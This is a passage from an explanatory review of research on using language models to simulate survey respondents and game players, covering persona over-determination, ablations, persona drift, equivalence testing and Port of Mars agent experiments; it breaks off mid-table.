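The over-determination is worst where a line in the persona resembles the question. On whether obedience and respect for authority are the most important values for children to learn, the persona-driven variation was 1.22 in GPT-5-mini's answers and 0.23 in people's. The model's figure exceeded the total variation among people, and two-thirds of its predictable variation came from a single line about following rules and doing what one is told. On whether governments should reduce income differences, a line about equal treatment accounted for 67% of the predictable variation in GPT-5-mini's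 answers and 14% in people's, which depended most on country. This is roughly what we would expect if the model treated the line most similar to the question as an instruction.

Other questions fit that explanation less well. The personas didn't state how satisfied the person was with life, so GPT-5-mini had to rely mainly on household income and health. Its answers correlated at 0.84 with the answers a regression on the human data predicts for each profile, and their average almost exactly matched the respondents' average. This is evidence that the model can infer an attitude from stated facts. It did much worse on interest in politics, where it answered "quite interested" for 88.6% of the personas, compared with 33.2% of the respondents.

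The removal experiment took 1,000 of the personas and left out the three most influential of their 31 attributes for each question. The variation explained by the persona fell from 0.427 to 0.230, and the model relied more on the remaining 28 attributes than when it had all 31. Its answers became more uniform and didn't indicate that any information was missing. The share of the most common answer rose from 45% to 55% on average, whereas by the mixture formula from Kang and colleagues, a less detailed persona should lead to more varied answers.

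All the prompts were in English and told the model to play a "consumer", which is an odd role for answering questions about immigration or religion. Florès also founded a company that sells synthetic samples, and he declares this interest. Neither point obviously explains why the models would overreact to the persona.

### Removing partisanship from a simulated social network

Overreaction can do more damage when simulated participants interact. In *The Challenge of Realistic Personas in Generative Agent-Based Modeling*, Michailidis and Santos (2026) ask whether such simulations are full of caricatures. They built a Twitter-like network of 500 agents, all run by GPT-4o mini, with personas drawn from the American National Election Studies. One persona described a 32-year-old data analyst from California, a strong Democrat who had voted for Joe Biden. It also stated that she loved Democrats,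 scientists and journalists and hated Donald Trump, the National Rifle Association and Christian fundamentalists.

At each step, an agent saw ten posts, five from accounts it followed and five chosen to favour the other party. It could repost one, share a news headline or do nothing. After reposting, it looked at the author's profile and decided whether to follow that account. Each simulation lasted 5,000 steps, and the researchers ran every version ten times.

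They removed the lists of loves and hates, then also the party, and finally the past vote. The agents still had an ideology, such as "slightly liberal", and opinions about the country's problems. To measure how far the network divided along party lines, the researchers used the E-I index:

EI = (E − I) / (E + I)

E is the number of links between supporters of different parties, and I is the number of links between supporters of the same party. The index is −1 if nobody follows anyone from the other party and 0 if the two kinds of link are equally common.

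Removing the statements from the public profiles alone made little difference. When the researchers also removed the loves, hates and party from the personas that controlled the agents' behaviour, links between the parties increased significantly. Removing the past vote strengthened the effect. Partisan agents also lost much of their advantage in getting reposts. Michailidis and Santos conclude that models treat statements in a persona as instructions.

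The ablation shows that the division depended on a few sentences, but removing them would have changed a faithful simulation too, since a strong Democrat who hates Trump probably follows fewer Republicans than someone known only to be slightly liberal. The comparison with real users is therefore more important for the argument. With full personas, there were almost no links between the parties, whereas Michailidis and Santos cite Twitter data in which 20% to 33% of partisan following crossed party lines. If these are shares of all links, they correspond to an E-I index between −0.60 and −0.34. This is only a rough benchmark, since the real platform had different users and a different feed, and Michailidis and Santos describe their results as preliminary.

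Part of the problem may be how the researchers turned survey answers into sentences. Respondents had rated groups and politicians from 0 to 100, and a rating above 90 became "You love" that person or group. The persona leaves out how mild or occasional the feeling might be. Michailidis and Santos recommend richer personas and routine ablations to find which sentences cause a result.

### Do agents act on their own preferences?

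Mooney and colleagues first surveyed each agent, then tested whether its behaviour in conversation followed from its own answers, which they call behavioural coherence. This avoids much of the instruction-following objection because behaviour is not checked only against the prompt.

The personas combined age, gender, region, type of neighbourhood and education, and some also had a stance on the topic. The nine topics ranged from Coca-Cola versus Pepsi to taxes. Each agent rated its agreement with statements about its topic, which gave a preference score from 1 to 5. It also answered nine yes-or-no questions that measured how open it was to persuasion, for example about second-guessing a choice after hearing another opinion. The researchers then paired agents to cover all combinations of preference, openness and stance. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, rated how far each pair agreed at the end of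 their conversation, from 1 (complete disagreement) to 5 (complete agreement).

They ran six tests on nine openly available models with 0.6 to 12 billion parameters. The middle column gives the results for Gemma-3-12B, one of the largest.

| Expected result | Gemma-3-12B | Models that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement falls as preferences move apart | Fell from 3.76 to 1.90 | 5 of 9 |
| More open pairs agree more | They did | 7 of 9 |
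| An instruction to take a firm stance raises agreement in like-minded pairs and lowers it in opposed pairs | Rose by 0.48 and 0.20 | 1 of 9 |
| Pairs with a shared dislike agree as much as pairs with a shared liking | 2.6 against 4.8 | 0 of 9 |
| With identical preferences, the topic makes no difference | Differences of up to 0.71 | 0 of 9 |
| Among opposed pairs, the least open agree least | They agreed most | 1 of 9 |

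Most models pass the first two tests, which measure broad trends, but no model passed more than one of the other four, which check particular combinations of traits. Agreement rose with preference convincingly enough that a researcher who plotted only that trend might have stopped testing. But two agents who both disliked something often failed to agree about it, and stubborn agents with opposite views yielded to each other more than open-minded ones did.

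These results are harder to explain as obedience, because the prompts did not tell the agents how much to agree. Chatbots' general tendency to be agreeable could explain why opposed pairs agreed too much, but not why agents with a shared dislike agreed so little. Perhaps the judge sometimes mistook their complaints about the topic for disagreement with each other, which would produce the same pattern.

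The expectations are open to question, because Mooney and colleagues took them from theories of attitudes and persuasion and did not put pairs of people through the same procedure. Real people who both dislike a tax might well disagree about what should replace it. The requirement that the topic make no difference at all is especially strict, since a large enough sample will reveal even a trivial effect, although an effect of 0.71 on a five-point scale isn't trivial. The models were also small by current standards, so the pass rates are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026. But researchers can use the design with any model, and it can reveal contradictions they would miss if they looked at the survey and the conversation separately.

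### Does the persona last through a conversation?

In the ADHD experiment described above, the model wrote about its workday only once. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues ran a second experiment to see what happens over a longer conversation. It consisted of 1,370 conversations of 18 turns each, in which another model asked neutral follow-up questions. After turns 6, 12 and 18, the simulated participant filled in the questionnaire, and the three raters scored everything it had said so far.

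| Persona | Self-report, turn 6 → 18 | Observer rating, turn 6 → 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.8 → 0.9 | 0.1 → 0.3 |
| Moderate | 16.8 → 16.8 | 13.2 → 10.8 |
| High | 28.2 → 28.4 | 17.5 → 14.0 |

The self-reports hardly changed, while the visible symptoms of the high persona declined by a fifth. The decline occurred in all seven models, ranging from 1.3 points for Gemini 3 Pro to 5.5 for GPT 5.1. Researchers using only questionnaires would have concluded that the personas were stable.

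The stable self-reports are less impressive than they look, because the model could still use the persona when it filled in the questionnaire at turn 18 and only had to match the items to it. To show the same traits in conversation, it had to keep producing relevant behaviour unprompted. The difference in level between the two measures is not necessarily a fault, since adults with ADHD and people who know them also give different accounts of the symptoms. The decline is more worrying for anyone who wants to simulate a long negotiation or group discussion.

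It is less clear that the persona itself faded. The conversation may have moved on to subjects where ADHD symptoms had little chance to appear, and a partner who asks only bland questions gives a speaker little to react to. The raters may also have judged long transcripts differently from short ones, and their agreement fell from 0.83 at turn 6 to 0.69 at turn 18. To separate these explanations, researchers could have the model describe a new workday at turn 18 and give the raters only that description. If the symptoms returned to their original level, the change of subject or the longer transcript would be a more likely cause of the decline than a fading persona.

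## How is a simulated pattern compared with a human one?

Pattern correspondence is the test of whether the flattening of visible symptoms in the ADHD experiment is realistic. Argyle and colleagues let researchers choose the statistic, but the steps of the test are fairly standard.

1. Choose human data with the same measures. The wording, answer options, population and year should match. GPT-3's vote shares went badly wrong once the options included "someone else".
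2. Build matching personas, ideally one for each respondent, and leave out the answers that the model is supposed to supply.
3. Before running the model, write down the statistic, the groups and the largest acceptable difference.
4. Compute the same statistic in both data sets, with the same categories and the same treatment of missing answers.
5. Compare the gap between the two results with the gap that sampling error alone would produce.

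Personas copied from human respondents keep the correlations between the copied traits. If each persona states an age and an income, the correlation between the two in the silicon sample matches the human one regardless of how the model answers. Only correlations that involve at least one of the model's answers can be used to test its fidelity.

Researchers often skip the third step. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) is an exception. It compares language models with published results from economic games, and Bin Tareaf deposited the acceptable differences in a public archive about three hours before the first run. For example, the average share of a sum of money that one player offers another had to be within 0.05 of the human average.

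### A worked example

In a hypothetical survey, 60% of group A and 40% of group B support a policy. The groups are the same size, and two models each simulate both groups.

| | Group A | Group B | Total | Gap | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 40% | 50% | 20 points | 0.20 |
| Exaggerating model | 90% | 10% | 50% | 80 points | 0.80 |
| Shifted model | 30% | 10% | 20% | 20 points | 0.25 |

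Phi is the correlation between two yes-or-no variables, here group and support. (Cramér's V for such a table is phi without its sign.) With equal groups it is

φ = (p_A − p_B) / (2 × √(p(1 − p)))

where p_A and p_B are the support in each group and p is the total. For people this gives 0.20 / (2 × 0.5) = 0.20.

The exaggerating model gets the total right and puts the groups in the right order, so it would pass the two checks researchers are most likely to run. But it turns a moderate disagreement into an almost complete division. The shifted model gets the gap between the groups right, but a researcher who trusted it would report that four in five people oppose a policy on which the population is evenly split. It could still be useful to someone who only wants to know how far apart the groups are.

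Whether a model reproduces the gap between groups depends on the measure. The shifted model's gap matches the human one exactly in percentage points, but is slightly too large in phi and clearly too large in odds. The odds of support are 2.25 times as high in group A as in group B among people, and 3.9 times as high in the model. A researcher who chooses the measure after seeing the results can usually find one that makes the model look better.

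### What each comparison can detect

| Comparison | Can detect | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Levels | Answers that are too high or too low overall | Errors in different groups that cancel out |
| Order of groups | A reversed difference | A difference that is far too large or small |
| Size of group differences | Exaggerated or flattened groups | A shift that all groups share |
| Correlation matrix | Links between answers that are missing, reversed or too strong | Unrealistic combinations of three or more answers |
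| Regression slopes | A link that runs through the wrong trait | Wrong levels |
| Spread within groups | Members of a group who are too alike | Answers given by the wrong members |
| Types of error | The wrong mistakes behind a realistic score | Mistakes made by the wrong people |

A regression can distinguish between different explanations for the same gap. Suppose support for a policy is 20 points higher in group A than in group B, in both the human and the simulated data. Among the humans, the whole gap is due to group A's higher income, but the model might base its answers on the group label alone. In a regression on both group and income, the coefficient for group would then be about zero in the human data and 20 points in the simulated data. This difference would matter to anyone using the model to predict how support would shift if incomes changed.

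The spread of answers needs a separate check because a simulation can match the human average even when none of its simulated participants answers like a real one. If half of a group answers 1 on a five-point scale and half answers 5, a model that answers 3 every time has the correct mean. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports a milder case on scales measuring quantitative and intuitive skills, where the simulated participants' means were close to those of the people they copied, but the simulated answers varied less between participants.

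A correlation matrix contains one number for every pair of answers, so researchers have to summarise how well two matrices match. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* uses two summaries. The correlation between the human and simulated lists of associations measures how closely their relative strengths match. The mean absolute difference measures how far the simulated associations are from the human ones on average. If three human associations are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and the simulated ones are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, the lists correlate perfectly, but the mean absolute difference is 0.4.

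It also matters whether the correlations are between individuals or between groups. In *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, Kumagae and Kaneko (2026) built artificial respondents by drawing each answer separately from the human answers in the same demographic group. Within a group, a respondent's answers to different questions are therefore independent. These respondents still scored 0.994 on a published measure of correlation structure, using American data from the World Values Survey, while two random halves of the human sample scored 0.995 against each other. The measure depends only on the distribution of each group's answers to each question, so shuffling those answers among the group's members doesn't change the score.

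Kumagae and Kaneko's alternative treats a respondent's 100 answers as one point and measures the distance from each human to the nearest simulated participant:

coverage gap = (95th percentile of human-to-simulated distances) / (95th percentile of human-to-human distances)

A second human sample scores 1.00. The artificial respondents scored 1.16, and the six language models in the main comparison scored between 1.20 and 1.28, so the models left some kinds of people without a close match. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) used a different method and found a similar problem. Its silicon samples had moderately accurate averages but combined answers in ways that bore little resemblance to human opinion.

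Some researchers check only whether an effect is statistically significant in both data sets. This is a poor test because significance depends on the sample size and the spread of the data as well as on the effect, and simulated samples can be as large as the budget allows. According to *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), some models gave significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people.

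### How close can a simulation get?

People don't always agree with themselves. Suppose that a model's answers match those of the matched respondents 60% of the time, and that respondents who take the survey again match their own earlier answers 80% of the time. It would be unreasonable to expect the model to match them 100% of the time, so researchers divide:

0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75

The model reaches 75% of the human benchmark. The retest figure of 0.80 is called a noise ceiling.

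Park, Zou and colleagues used such a ceiling for simulations of 1,052 Americans, who answered the same questions again after about two weeks. Stanford HAI's *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents* gave the original result as 85% of this ceiling. In the revised abstract of *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, simulations based on two-hour interviews reached 83% on General Social Survey questions, and those based on both interviews and surveys reached 86%. Simulations given only demographic facts reached 74%, so most of this accuracy was possible without the interviews.

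Agreement by chance inflates the ratio. If "yes" and "no" are equally common in the example, random guessing matches 50% of answers and scores 0.50 / 0.80 = 0.63. Subtracting the chance rate from both figures gives (0.60 − 0.50) / (0.80 − 0.50) = 0.33, so the model exceeds chance by only a third as much as human consistency does.

The benchmark also depends on the interval between the two surveys. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) points out that people's opinions change between surveys, so retest agreement understates how reliable their answers are. A long interval lowers the benchmark and makes a model look better. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, the current version of the Park study, participants were more consistent over two weeks than respondents in an older two-year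 panel on 108 of 131 shared questions. Researchers who have no retest of their own sometimes borrow a value from other studies, which is suitable only to the extent that the questions are similar. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), for example, uses a pooled value of 0.78 from published studies.

A model can also score above the ceiling. If everyone gives their usual answer 89% of the time and the opposite answer otherwise, a person's answers to two surveys will match 80% of the time (0.89² + 0.11²). A model that always gave each person's usual answer would match 89% of responses and score 1.11 (0.89 / 0.80). But it would be a flawed simulation, because it would be more consistent than any person.

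These ratios concern individuals, whereas Argyle and colleagues claimed fidelity only for groups. For a group pattern, the natural benchmark is a second human sample of the same size. Suppose the correlations in two random halves of a survey differ by 0.05 on average. If a silicon sample the size of one half has correlations that also differ from the human ones by 0.05 on average, it matches the human data as closely as a second human sample would.

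### Why "no significant difference" is not a match

Suppose the invented survey had only 20 people in each group, and a third model, also with 20 simulated participants per group, produced 50% support in both. The model shows no gap where the human gap is 20 points, yet a test of the difference between the two gaps gives p = 0.37, which is not significant. The samples are too small for the test to distinguish a model that reproduces the human gap from one that misses it entirely.

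As Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, explains, a non-significant result means only that the data would not be surprising if there were no difference. Researchers who want to claim a match have to test for one. They first choose a margin, the largest difference that would not matter for their purpose. The null hypothesis is then that the true difference is at least that large, and two one-sided tests try to reject it, one at the lower edge of the margin and one at the upper edge. If both reject at the 5% level, the results are equivalent within the margin. In practice, researchers can check whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside it:

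D ± 1.645 × SE(D)

D is the simulated gap minus the human gap. Its standard error combines the noise of all four groups, as in *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026). For percentages,

SE(D)² = Σ p(1 − p) / n, summed over the two human and two simulated groups.

With a margin of 10 points, the invented models give these results:

| | Participants per group | D | 90% interval | Result |
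|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model without a gap | 20 | −20 | −56 to +16 | Undetermined |
| Exaggerating model | 200 | +60 | +51 to +69 | Different |
| Shifted model | 200 | 0 | −10.3 to +10.3 | Undetermined |
| Shifted model | 400 | 0 | −7.3 to +7.3 | Equivalent |

The shifted model's gap is identical to the human one in both samples, but 200 participants per group are not quite enough to show that the true gaps are within 10 points of each other. A result can also be both significantly different and equivalent, because with 20,000 participants per group, a 3-point difference would be statistically significant but still well within the 10-point margin. The shifted model passes only the test of the gap. Its total is 30 points too low and would fail a separate test of levels.

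Generating more simulated participants helps only up to a point, because it doesn't reduce the human sampling error. With 200 people per group, the human gap has a standard error of 4.9 points, so no independent simulation can pass with a margin below 1.645 × 4.9 = 8.1 points. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) call this limit the precision floor in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* For a difference between two group means, no simulation can pass with a margin of 0.1 standard deviations unless the human study has at least 540 people per group. According to Lakens's sample-size table, an 80% chance of passing requires about 1,713 people per group, even if the simulation is perfect and adds no noise of its own.

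A margin can also be too generous. Shao and colleagues ask what would happen to a "simulation" that always predicts no effect. It passes whenever

|human effect| + 1.645 × SE(human effect) < margin

In the invented survey, the left side is 20 + 8.1 = 28.1 points. With a margin of 30, a model that produced no difference between the groups would pass, so passing would not be evidence that a model had learned the pattern.

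Shao and colleagues applied this check to GPT-4's predictions for 156 effects in survey experiments, in which respondents see different texts and researchers compare their answers. The predicted and actual effects correlated at 0.81. With a margin of 0.2 standard deviations, GPT-4 passed on 58 effects, but always predicting zero passed on 72, including 42 of the same effects. The 16 effects on which only GPT-4 passed are better evidence for it, since a model with equally noisy predictions and no real response to the texts would be expected to get only 1.58 such passes. That expected number rose to 48.9 when Shao and colleagues allowed the margin for each effect to be chosen after the predictions were known, which is a strong argument for fixing the margin beforehand.

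Choosing the margin remains a matter of judgement. Lakens suggests that psychologists without a theoretical or practical limit use the smallest effect their sample can reliably detect. This is a reasonable default for a replication but suits simulations less well, because a team with little human data would get a wider margin and an easier test. According to *Improved procedures and computer programs for equivalence assessment of correlation coefficients*, the usual equivalence test for correlations also has the wrong error rates when samples are small and margins are narrow.

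### Several kinds of fidelity in one study

In *Imperfectly Imperfect* (November 2026), Weatherhead, Belbasis and colleagues applied separate measures of fidelity to the same simulated participants. They gave 473 British and American adults questionnaires on personality and on how much they enjoy thinking (need for cognition), along with two tests of cognitive reflection, the tendency to question a first impulse. One item asks how much dirt is in a hole 3 feet deep, wide and long. The correct answer is none, because a hole is empty, but the tempting answer is 27 cubic feet. Participants also read conflicting evidence and then wrote about whether to keep a restaurant booking and whether to take a medication. Three language models coded these texts for 15 behaviours.

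The researchers then ran the same tasks on four models in seven runs, four of which used Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each run used 471 personas, which included demographics, personality scores, need for cognition and a reflection level from 0 to 4. The personas were either the participants' own profiles or artificial ones with the same statistical structure.

Marginal fidelity compares the distribution of scores on one measure:

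D = JS(P_human, P_model)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they differ more. It was 0.10 to 0.20 for need for cognition, but 0.34 to 0.74 for the reflection tests. Every simulated participant in the Claude Sonnet 4.6 runs got full marks on both tests, whatever its persona. Claude Sonnet 5's average on the older test was not detectably different from the human average, but only 20% of its simulated participants scored 2 or 3 out of 4, compared with 73% of people. Comparing only the averages would have missed this difference.

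Calibration fidelity compares the score a persona specifies with the score the simulated participant then obtains:

obtained score = α + β × specified score + error

This tests forward continuity, because it checks behaviour against the persona and doesn't need human responses. The specified scores explained 74% to 93% of the variance in the obtained scores for need for cognition, and 79% to 96% for the personality traits. The Claude Sonnet 4.6 runs have no such figure for reflection, because there was no variance to explain.

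Association fidelity subtracts the human correlation matrix from the simulated one:

Δ = R_model − R_human

Sixteen pairs of measures were correlated in people. Claude Sonnet 5 preserved 11 of these correlations, Gemini 3.5 Flash 13 and DeepSeek V4-Pro 10, and no run reversed one. This is limited evidence of fidelity because the personas already contained the human correlations between personality traits, and in the calibration results the models mostly reported the traits they had been given. The newer reflection test is more informative because the personas included no score for it. Its correlation with the older test was 0.36 in people, but 0.88 to 0.97 in the three runs where scores varied. The models seem to have treated the stated reflection level as an instruction to do well or badly on all such puzzles.

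Weatherhead and colleagues define "preserved" as not detectably different from the human result, rather than equivalent to it. Extraversion and agreeableness correlated at 0.18 in people and 0.10 in DeepSeek V4-Pro's simulation. This counts as preserved, although the interval for the difference runs from −0.20 to +0.06, and the correlation would fail an equivalence test with a margin of 0.10. With samples of this size, most of the weaker correlations would also fail, even if the simulated and human values were identical.

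Transfer fidelity concerns whether a trait predicts behaviour as it does in people. The researchers fitted the same regression to both data sets:

g(E(o)) = α + β × z(x) + γᵀc

Here o is the behaviour, x the trait, z(x) its standardised value and c the control variables. For behaviours that are either present or absent, g converts a probability to log odds. We compare β in people with β in the model. In people, higher scores on the newer reflection test reliably went with five behaviours. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each reproduced three of these links, and DeepSeek V4-Pro reproduced one. More reflective people were more likely to ask friends or family about the medication, but none of the three models reproduced this link. All three models also showed a link between reflection and checking a video's sources that was not found in people.

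One of the successful transfers resembles the shifted model in the worked example. With each additional correct answer on the reflection test, the odds of planning to consult regulators or official guidance rose by a factor of 1.33 among people and 1.40 among Claude Sonnet 5's simulated participants. But 30% of people planned to consult these sources, compared with 70% of the simulated participants. In each of the seven runs, 8 to 11 of the 15 behaviours were at least 20 percentage points more common among simulated participants than among people.

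The researchers also sorted answers to the reflection tests into correct, tempting but wrong, otherwise wrong, and missing. On the older test, Claude Sonnet 5 gave the tempting answer 33.3% of the time, the same as the human rate after adjusting for people who had seen the puzzles before. But half of its simulated participants made no mistakes, whereas mistakes were spread much more widely among the human participants.

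## How did the two tests work on agents playing Port of Mars?

In most of the earlier studies, simulated participants answered questions alone. In a game about a shared resource, each player's choices change what the others face, and one player's odd behaviour can ruin the whole group. Slumbers and colleagues tested forward continuity and pattern correspondence in such a game, Port of Mars, in June 2025. *A Generative Port of Mars*, by Slumbers, Leibo and Janssen, had outlined the project at a machine-learning workshop the year before. One model, gemini-1.5-flash-002, played all five players, who differed only in their prompts. The researchers chose this model because Google offered free access to it, and it is now several generations old.

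The human results for the pattern test come from a pilot study, *Keeping Up Shared Infrastructure on a Port of Mars* (Janssen, Gharavi and Yichao, 2020), in which 19 groups of five students played the game with printed cards. Marco Janssen, who led the pilot, also co-wrote the agent study.

### The game

The players act as the first long-term residents of Mars. They share infrastructure whose condition, called system health, starts at 100 and falls by 25 every round. If it reaches zero, everyone dies and nobody wins. Otherwise, the player with the most points wins.

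Each player has ten time blocks a round. A block spent on the infrastructure raises system health by one point. Players can also use blocks to buy resources, then spend combinations of resources on "accomplishments", which are worth points. Each role, such as the Politician or the Researcher, can produce one resource for two blocks and two others for three blocks, and can get the remaining two only by trading.

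The five players have to spend half of their 50 blocks, or five each, to replace the 25 points lost each round. A player who spends only two can get ahead as long as the others make up the difference. Over nine rounds the losses add up to 225 points, so a group that starts with 100 must put back more than 125, about 25 blocks per player, to survive.

In practice it needs more, because random events also do damage. A crop failure, for instance, lowers health by 20 points. Players draw one event a round, or two if health is below 65 and three if it is below 35. They don't know which events are in the deck or how many rounds they will play.

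Two of the fourteen accomplishments in each player's deck cost the player nothing and take health away from everyone. The students called these "dirty cards". How often a player takes an available dirty card and how many blocks the player spends on health together give a convenient measure of selfishness.

Slumbers and colleagues chose this game for several reasons. Little has been written about Port of Mars, whereas a model's training data probably includes a great deal about the standard laboratory games, so in those games the model might repeat published strategies instead of behaving like a player. The game also has a story, which is useful because money can't reward a model. The students had not played for money either. They received a ten-dollar gift card for taking part, a magnet if their group survived and a steel water bottle if they scored the most points. Finally, players face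 surprises over many rounds, as people do in many real dilemmas but not in simple two-choice games.

### How the agents remembered and planned

When the researchers gave the agents the full history of the game, the agents played badly and forgot the rules. Without it, they were inconsistent from round to round, for example buying resources that did not fit the accomplishment they had been working towards. The researchers settled on a compromise in which each agent carried three things forward:

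- a summary of the last round, with its trades, its health spending and the agent's view of the team meeting
- a health plan, stating how many blocks to spend on the infrastructure
- an accomplishment plan, naming the goal to work towards, which the agent could keep or change each round

In each round, the agents dealt with the event, held a meeting, updated their plans, spent their blocks, traded, and then claimed or discarded accomplishments. The model made most of these decisions for one agent at a time, but it wrote the entire meeting conversation in a single call, with all five personas in the prompt. The agents therefore never spoke to one another. Another call then wrote a short summary of the conversation for each agent, with instructions to reflect that agent's personality.

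The researchers also changed some of the game's vocabulary. "Time blocks" became "coins", for example, because the model had trouble with the original term.

These arrangements made the game playable, but they affect what a test of forward continuity can establish. When an agent planned its health spending, chose a goal or proposed a trade, the researchers prompted it to consider its personality traits. The prompts also contained worked examples. In one, a player who is ambitious and puts individual success first keeps a goal that would lower the port's health by 12 points. In another, a cautious player avoids goals that damage the port. Every agent saw the same examples, so none received a direct order, but the prompts had already linked traits to the behaviour the researchers were going to measure.

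### Selfish and cooperative players

Slumbers and colleagues ran only two of the four tests. They postponed backward continuity, and they left out the Social Science Turing Test because they had no human transcripts to compare with the agents' conversations. That comparison looks feasible now, since a later study of Port of Mars recorded its human players' messages to each other.

To test forward continuity, the researchers made some agents altruistic, cooperative, empathetic, generous and selfless, and others self-centred, selfish, uncooperative and Machiavellian. They predicted that the cooperative agents would spend more on health and take fewer dirty cards than the selfish ones.

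| Persona | Health spending | Dirty cards taken when available | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 8.3 ± 1.9 | 25% | 8.8 ± 0.8 |
| Cooperative | 40.8 ± 1.9 | 11% | 3.7 ± 0.4 |

The health figures must be totals for a whole game, since a player has only ten blocks a round. Selfish agents spent about a fifth as much on health as cooperative ones and took dirty cards more than twice as often. Both differences are large and in the predicted direction, so the model passes at least the easiest version of the test. It might have passed by following instructions, and that explanation is stronger here than in most of the studies in the section on forward continuity because of the worked examples. Running the same personas without them would show how much of the difference the examples produced.

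The size of the gap also depends on who played with whom, which Slumbers and colleagues do not report for this test. Five players who spent 8.3 blocks each would together add only 42 points of health, and their port would collapse by the sixth round even without damage from events. If the selfish agents played together, part of their low total may reflect short games. If they played with cooperative agents, they were relying on their partners to keep the port going, which is a more interesting result.

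### Social value orientation

The next experiment replaced the lists of adjectives with a number. Social value orientation (SVO) is an angle that measures how much a person weighs others' outcomes against their own. Picture a circle with the player's own outcome on the horizontal axis and the average outcome of the others on the vertical axis. A player with angle θ then values a result as

value = cos θ × own outcome + sin θ × others' average outcome

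At 0° only the player's own outcome counts, and at 45° the others' outcomes count equally. At 60° they count about 1.7 times as much. At −15° their weight is slightly negative, so the player would give up a little to make the others worse off. Psychologists divide the scale into four categories: competitive (below −12.04°), individualistic (up to 22.45°), prosocial (up to 57.15°) and altruistic (above that).

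Each group had one agent at each of −15°, 0°, 15°, 30° and 60°, with the five roles assigned at random. The agents at −15° and 60° behaved very differently from each other.

| | −15° | 60° |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks spent on health per round | 3 | 7 |
| Dirty cards taken when available | 60% | 20% |
| Points | 10 | 4 |

Agents with low angles also rejected more trades and more often asked for more than they offered. Health spending rose with the angle, which Slumbers and colleagues count as further evidence of forward continuity. Dirty-card use did not fall as steadily. The researchers suggest that a prosocial player can take a dirty card and repair the damage by spending more on health, so taking one does not necessarily show selfishness.

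Graded personas make this a better test than two lists of opposite adjectives, but the wording of the prompt still contributed to the result. The prompt listed the four categories with their names, and an agent at −15° first classified itself as competitive, then concluded that it should put its own results first. The model may have responded to the word "competitive" much more than to the angle.

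#### How people with different angles play

The agents can be compared with humans because Janssen, Balakrishna and colleagues measured SVO among students who played Port of Mars online (*Collective Action within an Environment of Unknown Unknowns*, 2024). Before the game, each student answered six questions about dividing resources between themselves and another person, and the researchers calculated the angle from the answers. The students played 41 games. The researchers dropped eight in which a bot had replaced a player who left or stopped responding, and analysed the remaining 33, which had 165 players.

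More prosocial students spent more on health, as did more prosocial agents. In a regression that controlled for the state of the game and other traits, each additional degree of SVO was associated with 0.017 more blocks per round (standard error 0.007). Over the 75 degrees between the agents at −15° and 60°, that slope gives a difference of about 1.3 blocks per round, but the agents differed by 4. The agents seem to have responded to SVO about three times as strongly as the students did.

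That ratio is rough. Six survey questions measure a person's orientation with some error, which tends to flatten the human slope, while the prompt sets the agent's angle exactly. The calculation also extends the human slope into a range with hardly any humans. Of the 165 students, 136 were prosocial, 27 individualistic, 2 competitive and none altruistic. The two agents that showed the clearest contrast represent types that were almost or entirely absent from the human sample.

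The agents' survival rate is harder to reconcile with the human pattern. In the online study, members of surviving groups had an average angle of 32.6° and members of failed groups 29.1°, a small but statistically significant difference (p = 0.013). The agents averaged 18°, yet 81% of their games ended in survival, compared with 15 of the 41 online games (37%). If low angles put a group at risk, the agents should have failed more often than the students.

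Slumbers and colleagues offer two explanations. The model may have a cooperative tendency that the persona does not fully override, or the compulsory meeting each round may have helped. Evidence from newer models makes the first explanation plausible. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026), five newer models played a simpler game without personas. Four of them contributed about the same at every positive risk of disaster, whereas human groups in the original experiment met the target in half of their games at 90% risk and in none at 10%.

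It is unclear, though, which human survival rate the agents should match. In the card-game pilot, where students sat around a table and talked, 18 of the 19 groups survived. The same game produced survival rates of 95% and 37% among students at the same university, and the agents' 81% lies between the two.

Agents with low angles scored more points, and the human winners in the online study were also less prosocial than the rest of their groups. The game's rules make this part of the agreement with people likely, because players can put any block they don't spend on the infrastructure's health towards points. Almost any players who differed in how much they spent on health would tend to show the same pattern.

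### The four cultural groups

To test pattern correspondence, Slumbers and colleagues returned to the 2020 pilot. Janssen and colleagues had surveyed the students' views of society along two dimensions. The first runs from hierarchical people, who expect resources and respect to follow social rank, to egalitarian people, who prefer a more equal distribution. The second runs from individualists, who rely on themselves, to communitarians, who rely on the groups they belong to. Combining the dimensions gives four cultural groups.

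The agents' personas were short descriptions of the same four groups. Slumbers and colleagues attribute them to Zanocco and Jones (2018), in *Cultural Worldviews and Political Process Preferences*, who studied these worldviews in a national survey of 900 people. Slightly shortened, the personas were:

| Cultural group | Persona |
|---|---|
| Hierarchical individualist | Values social order and respects authority, but stresses personal freedom and achievement within that order |
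| Egalitarian individualist | Puts personal achievement first, sees interactions as negotiations and values free competition |
| Hierarchical communitarian | Values a structured society with clear roles and puts the community's welfare first |
| Egalitarian communitarian | Values the collective highly and avoids decisions that harm anyone |

The results for agents and students were as follows. A finishing position of 1 is the best of five.

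| | Dirty cards: agents | Dirty cards: students | Points: agents | Finishing position: students | Health spending: agents | Health spending: students |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical individualist | 15% | 14.3% | 6.2 ± 0.5 | 3.2 | 13 ± 1.4 | 51.4 ± 4.2 |
| Egalitarian individualist | 13% | 14% | 7.2 ± 0.6 | 2.7 | 17 ± 1.7 | 52.5 ± 8.5 |
| Hierarchical communitarian | 7% | 11.5% | 3.7 ± 0.7 | 3.2 | 34 ± 2.2 | 51.7 ± 7.3 |
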